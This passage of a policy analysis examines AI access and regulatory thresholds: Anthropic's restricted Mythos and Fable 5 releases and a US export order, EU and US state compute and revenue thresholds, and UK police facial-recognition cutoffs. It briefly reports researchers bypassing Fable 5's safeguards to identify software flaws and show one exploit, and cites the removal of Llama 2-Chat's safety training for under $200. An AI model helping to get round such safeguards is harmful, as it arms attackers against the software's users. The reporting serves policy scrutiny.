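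FINMA, which supervises Swiss banks, warned that giving them Mythos immediately could itself create systemic risk, because the model's findings might overwhelm the teams that respond to security incidents. This concern supports admitting banks gradually and helping them prepare, but it is a weaker reason to exclude a large bank that already has a capable security team.

Anthropic was also not solely responsible for the delay. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in the spring the US administration cited security and a shortage of computing power when it opposed adding the 70 companies, which would have brought the total to roughly 120 organisations. Anthropic's spokesperson denied the shortage, telling Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). If European banks were among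 the 70, the White House may have kept them out after Anthropic had chosen them.

### Did the criterion favour American firms?

Choosing organisations by their role in critical software was bound to favour American firms at first, because US companies make most of the world's widely used operating systems, browsers and cloud services. A list with equal numbers of American and European software makers would probably have protected fewer people.

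The criterion explains the choice of banks less well. JPMorganChase runs critical systems, but so do HSBC and BNP Paribas, which are also among the world's largest banks. Anthropic may have had good reasons to begin with JPMorganChase, such as an existing relationship or stronger security, but it did not publish them.

The figure of 100 million people could also favour large countries. Germany has the EU's largest population, about 84 million, so a power company that served every German and nobody else would fall short, while a US company that served one American in three would exceed the figure. Anthropic used the figure to describe most partners, not as a strict minimum, and an attack can affect people beyond a company's own customers. But if Anthropic ranks applicants by the number of people at risk, a national utility in a small country will rank low even if everyone there depends on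 it.

The launch list alone can't show whether Anthropic favoured American applicants, because that also depends on how many American and foreign organisations met the criterion. Suppose Anthropic admitted 45 American organisations and 5 foreign ones. If 270 American and 30 foreign organisations had met the criterion, it would have admitted one in six from each group. If 200 American and 100 foreign organisations had met it, Anthropic would have admitted 22.5% of the American organisations and 5% of the foreign ones.

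To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need the number of eligible organisations in each country, the number that applied or that Anthropic considered, and the date and reason for each decision. They would also need to know which candidates the White House opposed. The dates matter because a bank that joins in September may count as admitted even though it has missed most of the head start.

Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the main US civilian cyber defence agency also lacked access to the model, although other US agencies were using it. This counts against simple favouritism towards Americans, but one agency's exclusion is little evidence of how Anthropic treated comparable American and European banks.

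### The export order of June 12

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence for particular transactions. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of chip equipment to specific customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model.

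The restriction applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a US company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer at its California office, the law treats this as an export to India. US export rules ordinarily exempt lawful permanent residents. To comply, a company therefore has to know a person's citizenship and often their immigration status, which it cannot learn from an internet address.

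Applying this idea to a chatbot was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export unless technology or source code was transferred. A person who types a question into Fable 5 does not receive the model's files. Congress was also considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought Commerce lacked that power.

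The letter relied partly on a rule against diverting technology to military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about such services. But it found no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for every foreign person, a requirement that applied to a Canadian hospital as much as to a Russian intelligence agency.

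Commerce also named two models without publishing a capability threshold, so another developer could not test its own model to learn whether it would need a licence. Mythos Preview was apparently outside the order, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that Cisco and the security company Dragos kept using it. ENISA did not have access, and accounts differ on why. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reported that the agency had lost access after the order, while Outlook Business reported that it had been invited but not given access.

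### Why Americans lost access too

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, who were still legally allowed to use Fable 5.

An invented example shows how much a nationality rule depends on verification. Suppose a model has 500,000 American users, 10 of them attackers, and 500,000 foreign users, 90 of them attackers, and that missing an attacker is 7,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless user. Harm is measured below in units of one wrongly blocked user.

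| Choice | Attackers missed | Harmless users blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everyone | 100 | 0 | 700,000 |
| Block only foreign users | 10 | 499,910 | 569,910 |
| Block everyone | 0 | 999,900 | 999,900 |

Blocking foreign users does the least harm of the three choices if the company can check nationality. A company that can't check must block everyone to obey the rule, which is worse than having no rule. A government would still prefer a total shutdown if it considered each missed attacker more than about 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block. That government should openly weigh the burden on its own citizens, because the shutdown would block them too.

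The burden was limited in some respects, since Anthropic had released the models only three days earlier and Claude Opus 4.8 remained available. But companies that had already built Fable 5 into their products had to find each connection and redirect it to another model. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised them in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to also check indirect uses, such as a sales tool that sends requests to the model. A US employer might otherwise unknowingly give a foreign employee access. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

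Every US organisation that used Mythos 5 for defence also lost access to it, even though the government's stated purpose was to protect national security. Camille Stewart Gloster, who runs a cybersecurity advisory firm, told Bloomberg Law that the halt would cut short an early period of experimentation (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*).

Anthropic's reason for a total shutdown is convincing for Fable 5, which it had offered to the general public. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, because a few known organisations had that model and employers can check their staff's citizenship, as US defence contractors routinely do. Anthropic could perhaps have restored Mythos 5 within days to partners that completed such checks, but it would still have needed a way to stop its own foreign engineers from using the model.

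### The evidence for the order

Anthropic said on June 12 that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It wrote in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had reported a technique that led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw.

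Anthropic later tested other models and said that many weaker ones could find the same flaws. All eight models it listed for the single demonstration could reproduce it, including one from OpenAI's previous generation and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If this is correct, the order did little to keep the reported ability away from foreign attackers, who could use another model. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but its claim is specific enough for anyone with the Amazon report to check.

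The administration's account differed from Anthropic's, which concerned Fable 5. An official told Axios, in *Scoop: Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, that another company claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards. The official added that the government had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release and wanted the model locked down until its own security systems were stronger. Anthropic had a similar reason for Project Glasswing, which was to give defenders time to prepare. The need for time is a reason to delay a release, but it doesn't explain why a trusted British or Japanese defender should wait longer than an American one.

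Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the order before Congress in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that other departments had not carried out the joint review that licence applications receive, because the law did not require one for such letters. Without a published evaluation, outsiders can't judge whether Commerce had found a danger beyond the one Amazon reported. Secrecy may have protected sensitive details, but Commerce could have described the level of ability that concerned it without revealing how to bypass a safeguard.

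### How access returned

Access returned in stages, starting on June 26, when Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the list at more than 100 US institutions. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

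The order of return shows how the restriction changed along the way.

| User | Needed a licence under the June 12 letter? | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| American using Fable 5 | No | July 1 |
| French citizen in Paris using Fable 5 | Yes | July 1 |
| American using Mythos 5 at an approved US organisation | No | From June 26 |
| French employee using Mythos 5 at the same organisation | Yes | From June 26 |
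| French employee using Mythos 5 at a foreign Glasswing partner | Yes | Still under discussion on June 30 |

Of the two French employees, the one with an American employer could regain access first. By then, access depended more on a person's organisation than on their nationality. The organisations on the approved list were American, so foreign companies still had to wait. Semafor also reported US concern about a partner with links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Such links may justify excluding one company, but not delaying partners in every other foreign country.

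In return for the withdrawal of the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future releases. DW reports that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that OpenAI had meanwhile limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. That arrangement was formally voluntary, but it let the government influence which organisations received the model first.

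Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not give a rate. Programmers in the United States and elsewhere therefore faced additional refusals even after the export controls ended.

On October 6 Anthropic opened three tiers of cyber access that security teams can apply for, and began moving Glasswing members into one of them. If it publishes the number of applications, approvals and refusals by country, along with waiting times, outsiders will be able to check whether comparable American and foreign teams now have the same chance of getting access.

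## Compute and revenue thresholds in law

Unlike the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, AI laws in the EU and three American states use published numerical thresholds, so developers can usually work out whether they meet one. The thresholds apply to the computing power used to train a model and to the revenue of the company that trained it. Both are proxy thresholds, since neither measures what a model can do.

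The compute and revenue thresholds in these laws determine which developers must test their models, report serious incidents and publish their safety plans. None of the laws blocks a user's request. In California, New York and Illinois, the compute and revenue thresholds also determine which companies must define capability thresholds and describe them publicly. A company's legal duty to disclose the capability thresholds that affect biologists or security testers therefore depends on its size.

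### Why legislators count operations

A capability test needs a nearly finished model and skilled staff, and the biology tests showed that the result can still be unclear. A developer knows its training compute much earlier. According to the preamble of the EU's AI Act, cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, training takes so much planning that a company should know before it finishes a model whether it will exceed the compute threshold.

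California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the act's definitions every year, according to AGORA's archive copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the act will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but is harder for outsiders to verify, because companies often keep their training figures secret.

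*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* accepts that compute is easy to measure before training but calls it coarse, because better algorithms keep changing how capable a model can be for a given amount of training compute. It recommends using compute as a floor, so capability tests can move a model with little training compute into a stricter class, but good test results can't move a model with a lot of compute into a looser one.

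### The EU line at 10^25

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", the legal test for systemic risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, also lets the Commission apply the stricter rules to a model below this threshold by designating it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the criteria for designation, which include the number of parameters and the size or quality of the training data.

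A company above the threshold can contest the presumption of systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the company must show from the model's capabilities that it poses no such risk. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model might succeed.

In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission said it chose the number to "capture the most advanced models", which at the time came from a handful of companies. The number therefore described the leading models of the day, and nobody had measured whether models become dangerous at that point.

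This makes the threshold hard to update. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The threshold has to rise as training runs grow if it is meant to identify the few most advanced models, but it has to fall if it is meant to mark a certain level of ability, because developers learn to reach that level with less compute. For example, if the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026, an eighth of the threshold.

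In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported on an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's consolidated text of July 27, 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

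### The American line at 10^26

The higher American figure comes from Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order did not explain the number and used it as a stopgap until the Commerce Department could set its own technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the 10^26 figure. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold matches the order's.

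According to its findings, California's SB 53 is meant to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind them. This aim has the same problem as the EU's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those 200 will not be among the most advanced models of their time.

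### Estimating a model's training compute

Outsiders can estimate training compute from two numbers that many developers publish:

**operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. For each token the model reads, each parameter takes part in about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

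| Model | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% of the line | 6% of the line |
| 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times the line | 38% of the line |

The second row matches Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B. Austria's regulator RTR also puts that model at about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. European law therefore presumes that the model poses systemic risk, but California law doesn't classify it as a frontier model.

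A developer can also adjust its training plans to stay below a threshold. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the EU threshold after about 23.8 trillion tokens. A developer that had planned to train it on 24 trillion could stop at 23 trillion to avoid the presumption, and the model would probably be almost as good.

### What the estimate leaves out

The formula assumes that every token passes through the whole network, but many large models use only part of it for each token. A hypothetical model might have 600 billion parameters, with 40 billion active per token, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. Counting all the parameters gives 5.4 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold, while counting only the active ones gives 3.6 × 10^24, which is well below it and much closer to the compute the developer used.

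The estimate also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the 70-billion-parameter model produced 7 trillion tokens and trained on all of them, it would need another 3.9 × 10^24 operations. That would bring its total to 1.02 × 10^25, just above the EU threshold, provided that both steps count as training. The three state laws explicitly count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, but an outsider who knows only the size of the original training data can't tell how much compute they used. This gap is growing, since Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training.

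Some of those improvements don't come from training. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains on complex problems when models use more compute to work through intermediate steps before they answer. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a 70-billion-parameter model that produces 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses 7 × 10^15 operations, a hundred times as many as for a 500-token reply. The longer reasoning may make the model much more capable, but its legal status stays the same because its training compute has not changed.

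Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, is probably the biggest gap in compute thresholds. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens written by a larger model takes about 9.6 × 10^22 operations, roughly a hundredth of the EU threshold and a thousandth of the American one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model can still count as a general-purpose model if the larger one does, but only the ordinary duties then apply.

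The RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate first passed it, offered a partial remedy by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if their compute cost more than $5 million. Training the 8-billion-parameter model would cost about $130,000, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Even if a 405-billion-parameter model wrote all the training text, the total would be about $2.4 million, so the clause would not have covered this model either. The 2026 version of the law has no such clause.

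### The revenue test in three states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use nearly the same compute and revenue tests. A frontier developer is one that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a foundation model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* confirms both figures for the Illinois law as signed.

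All frontier developers must publish a short report on each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework with capability thresholds and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor. In New York, the civil penalties in the amended act, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that neglects its duties under the act faces none of these fines.

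The $500 million figure came from bargaining. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that legislators raised it from $100 million to address opponents' concerns. New York's original test, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models. The National Law Review reports that Governor Hochul then negotiated the switch to California's revenue test so that the two states would have a common benchmark. A common test is useful to companies that operate in both states, but neither account mentions any estimate of risk or compliance costs.

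Small firms are also probably not the main beneficiaries of the revenue test. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. Few small firms can pay that, so the compute test already exempts most of them. The revenue test adds an exemption for well-funded companies that don't sell much yet, such as a start-up that has raised $5 billion and has no product. It also applies with a delay, so a developer with revenue of $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become "large" until January 2028.

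The revenue test counts sales from any business. A supermarket chain with sales of $600 million would become a large frontier developer as soon as it trained its first frontier model, and so would a laboratory it controlled.

| Developer | EU: 10^25 operations | States: 10^26 operations | States: $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company with a model at 3 × 10^26 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
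| Well-funded start-up with the same model and few sales | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Open-weight developer with a model at 3.8 × 10^25 | Caught | Missed | Missed, whatever its revenue |
| Small firm with a distilled model that is very good at biology | Missed, unless the Commission designates the model | Missed | Missed |
| Bank that lightly fine-tunes another company's frontier model | Missed | Probably missed | Missed if the compute test misses it |

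### Open-weight developers

The EU exempts open-source developers from some duties if their models fall below the systemic-risk threshold. Uuk (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that a company releasing such a model under a free and open-source licence needs only a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Once the model carries systemic risk, the company must also provide technical documentation, give information to downstream developers, evaluate the model, run adversarial tests on it, report serious incidents and secure it against intruders. Closed developers must provide the documentation and information even below the threshold, so crossing it adds more duties for open-source developers than for closed ones.

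A good reason to be stricter with powerful open models is that developers can't monitor their use, repair their safeguards or withdraw access after publishing the weights. *MAIAM* cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in compute. But some of the duties suit open models badly. Guarding weights against theft achieves little once anyone can download them, and a developer that can't see how people use its model will learn of few incidents. If a developer keeps its model closed because of these duties, others lose out, such as hospitals that need to run a model on their own computers or speakers of languages that the big companies neglect.

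The state laws treat open and closed frontier models alike. Making a model available for copying or modification counts as deployment, so publishing the weights triggers the reporting duties. Crowell & Moring add that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible in the three states. A company with an online service could block users in New York, but an open-weight developer can't once people have downloaded the weights.

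New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. A Boston university that trained a model and released it in New York would not be exempt. This is a rare case of one of these laws openly distinguishing by location, though it matters little for now because few universities can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

### Companies that modify another company's model

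Most businesses clearly fall outside the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York law. The status of companies that fine-tune those models is less clear, because fine-tuning changes the model itself.

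Suppose a bank takes a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and spends another 10^22 adapting it to its contracts. All three laws count the original training run together with later modifications, so one could argue that the bank has trained a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing power. The bank itself used only a tiny fraction of it, so it is probably not covered. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version before signature, lacks those words, so the bank's status there is less clear. A bank with revenue over $500 million would have good reason to check, because it would be a large frontier developer if it were covered.

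Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company could use 10^24 operations to modify that model without taking on those duties, but the same work on a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations would make it a provider. The rule is a sensible way to find out who did most of the work but a poor guide to danger, because the more powerful the original model is, the more a company can change without taking responsibility for it. For example, removing a model's safeguards for $200 would use far less compute than the limit.

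### Sparing small firms and missing small models

One argument for size tests is that much of the cost of compliance is the same for a small company as for a large one. If the paperwork, risk assessments and audit cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 0.4% of it and one with $10 million would spend 20%. The smaller company might give up, leaving customers with fewer suppliers. The California committee also notes that progress in AI has come mostly from larger training runs, so the models that need the most compute are generally the most advanced. If that remains true, a law that ignores small models would miss little of the risk.

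But this may not remain true for long. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation. Anthropic expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within a year. Some of them may need much less compute than Anthropic did, and a small firm's sales don't affect how much harm its model could do.

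Whether it is reasonable to exempt small firms therefore depends largely on how long after the first dangerous model a small one gains the same ability. If it takes several years, governments and companies can use what they learn from the big developers to prepare. If it takes a few months, the exemption covers models almost as dangerous as those the law was written for.

The EU's approach is better suited to this uncertainty because evidence about a model can override the compute figure in both directions. It will work for small models only if the Commission hears about them in time, and the Act provides for warnings from a scientific panel. The state laws have no such correction, so they cover a harmless model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not a dangerous one trained with 10^24. California encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

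A short mandatory test for dangerous abilities, applied to models well below 10^26 operations, would close part of this gap and cost much less than the full duties. California could add one after the Department of Technology's first review, due by January 1, 2027, but the department can only make recommendations. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power in the same round of concessions that raised the revenue threshold.

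## A match threshold in UK police facial recognition

When British police search for a face in their national database, the software returns only images whose similarity to the submitted one meets a cutoff score. This cutoff applies to single pairs of faces and isn't used to decide whether a model is dangerous, so it is not a capability threshold. It is still a useful comparison because a laboratory measured how different settings affect different groups, and documents show why police leaders changed the cutoff and then changed it back.

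### How a search works

The Police National Database contains about 19 million custody images, photographs police take of people they detain. Officers can compare a picture of an unknown person, for example from a doorbell camera, with these images. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), police forces and other agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month. The technique is called retrospective facial recognition because police use it after an event, whereas live facial recognition scans people as they walk past a camera.

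The software, made by Cognitec, gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists the images that score above the cutoff, with the most similar first. If the person in the picture isn't in the database, all the listed images show other people. A lower cutoff makes the right person more likely to appear on the list, but it also adds more images of other people.

### Error rates at five settings

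The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec version that police use. The laboratory, a measurement institute, ran the test for the Home Office with photographs of 401 volunteers, including police cadets under 18, actors and extras. The photographs included selfies, outdoor snapshots and posed portraits. The laboratory searched them against about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and white people.

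In 3,513 of the searches, the database contained another picture of the volunteer. With no cutoff, the software ranked that picture first in all but three of these searches. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database, so any image that scored above the cutoff was a false match. The false positive identification rate is the share of these 3,914 searches that returned at least one false match.

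| Cutoff | Right image found | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The laboratory's headline figures of 0.04% for white, 4.0% for Asian and 5.5% for Black subjects are all for the 0.80 setting. At that setting, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, so the figure for Black subjects averages two very different rates. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those aged 42 and over.

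The laboratory found statistically significant differences in false positive rates at 0.80. White subjects had a lower rate than Asian and Black subjects, and Black men had a lower rate than Black women, but the difference between Asian and Black subjects was not significant. At 0.85 the differences were too small to be significant, and at 0.90, the strictest setting, there were no false positives. But to eliminate false positives by using 0.90, the police would have to accept unequal rates of missed matches, because at that setting the system found the right image for 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of white subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects.

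Wilding and Boffey's investigation for Liberty Investigates and the Guardian, *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. This is correct at 0.80, where the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%, but the multiple is unreliable because white volunteers had so few false matches. The standard error for white subjects as a whole was as large as the rate itself, which is what one volunteer with false matches would produce. At 0.70 the multiple for women falls to about five, but the gap grows from about 10 percentage points to 57, so an auditor who looked only at the multiple would conclude that a looser cutoff was fairer.

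### Who appears on the list

The groups in the table describe the person in the search photograph, but a false match mainly affects the stranger whose custody image the software returns. That stranger usually belongs to the same group. To estimate who these strangers would be, the laboratory adjusted its results to match the ethnicity and sex of people arrested in England and Wales.

At a cutoff of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the false matches that came first on a list but only about 1% of the arrests. White men made up 29% of these false matches and 69% of the arrests. The real database does not have equal numbers of each group, so these shares would differ there. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect the lists more than the algorithm's bias does.

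Any cutoff still protects everybody to some extent. Without one, every search for an absent person returns a stranger, but a cutoff of 0.70 reduces this to 13% for the same mix of searches. By the laboratory's figures, the number of Black women wrongly placed first falls from about four per 100 searches to about one, and the number of white men from 47 to about four. White men benefit much more, so Black women make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

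### The police raise the cutoff and lower it again

The minister Sarah Jones said in a parliamentary answer (*Police*, 2026) that the Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024 and that its ministers learned of the bias that October. Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, then ordered a higher cutoff, at which the bias was much smaller.

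Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed the decision the following month. But the police inspectorate found that the council told chief constables about the higher cutoff in November 2024 and lowered it again later that month, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

According to the council's documents, the higher cutoff significantly reduced bias by race, age and gender but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Amanda Blakeman, the chief constable responsible for the database, said the council had lowered the cutoff "to best protect the public from those who could cause harm", as DESIblitz reports.

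A lower cutoff misses fewer offenders but produces more wrong matches, and a police force could reasonably accept many wrong matches to catch a violent offender. But the people who might be wrongly matched did not know that anyone was choosing a cutoff. The council could also have considered a compromise, such as using the lower cutoff only for serious crimes.

Neither the Home Office nor the council would tell Wilding and Boffey which cutoff police were using in December 2025. The Home Office said that, at that cutoff, the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. In the laboratory's published results, the software reaches that rate only at cutoffs of about 0.80 or below. If the Home Office was relying on the same results, police were using a cutoff at which at least 9.9% of the laboratory's searches for Black women who were not in the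 database returned someone else.

The Home Office says the bias appears "in a limited set of circumstances". This may refer to searches for people who are not in the database, but the police can't know in advance which searches those are.

### What the fall from 56% to 14% can show

The strongest evidence for the forces' complaint comes from the council's documents. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14% under the higher cutoff, so three quarters of the searches that would previously have returned a possible match no longer did.

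These percentages count lists with at least one face, whether or not any face was the right one, so they can't show how many offenders the police would have missed. Two invented cases, each with 100 searches, fit the percentages equally well.

| Case | What the list contains | Old cutoff | New cutoff | Lists lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good photographs | The right person | 15 | 14 | 1 |
| Good photographs | Only strangers | 41 | 0 | 41 |
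| Poor photographs | The right person | 50 | 14 | 36 |
| Poor photographs | Only strangers | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In the first case, the higher cutoff removes 41 useless lists, and the police lose one correct match. In the second, they lose 36 correct matches. The reversal would be very hard to defend in the first case, but the forces would have a strong argument for it in the second.

The laboratory's results favour the first case, since raising the cutoff from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches only from 99.0% to 91.9%. But its photographs were generally good, and a blurred image from a security camera may score poorly even against the right person. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that a different system correctly identified 86% to 94% of subjects in the laboratory, depending on the group, but only 50.7% when Essex Police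 tested it with paid actors at the same setting. The police test involved live recognition of people in motion, so the result may not carry over to still pictures, but it suggests that conditions can greatly affect accuracy, which makes the second case more plausible.

The inspectorate found that the higher cutoff reduced successful matches as well as false ones, so the police did lose something. Biometric Update's account includes no figure for either reduction. The police could have measured both by running the same past searches at both settings and checking the lost matches against the outcomes of the investigations. The 42-point fall is good evidence that officers had fewer leads, but without such a comparison it is poor evidence that they caught fewer criminals.

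### Does human review catch the errors?

The Home Office's main reply to the bias findings is that people make every decision. A trained operator compares the faces, and an investigating officer then reviews any match the operator accepts. Police must treat the result as intelligence, not evidence, and look for other information that supports it before they act. If this works, a false match usually takes a few minutes of an officer's time and doesn't affect the person wrongly matched, which would justify a fairly low match threshold.

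The laboratory did not test this review. The task is also harder than it sounds, because the software gives the operator the faces it scores as most similar to the suspect's, so a stranger at the top of the list may look very much like the suspect.

In November 2026 HM Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) published evidence that the review is unreliable. According to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, less experienced investigators did not always know that they had to confirm a match by other means. Biometric Update reports that about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, nearly two thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year.

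Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, which could reveal such mistakes. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales audited at least that share. Seven had not appointed an auditor, and 22 sent incomplete information or none.

Nobody knows how many people the errors have harmed. According to the council's documents from November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but a force that doesn't check its records could easily overlook one. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that retrospective facial recognition was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the software and taken inappropriate action, but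 the inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

### The regulator finds out late

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), Deputy Commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. She asked the Home Office for urgent clarity.

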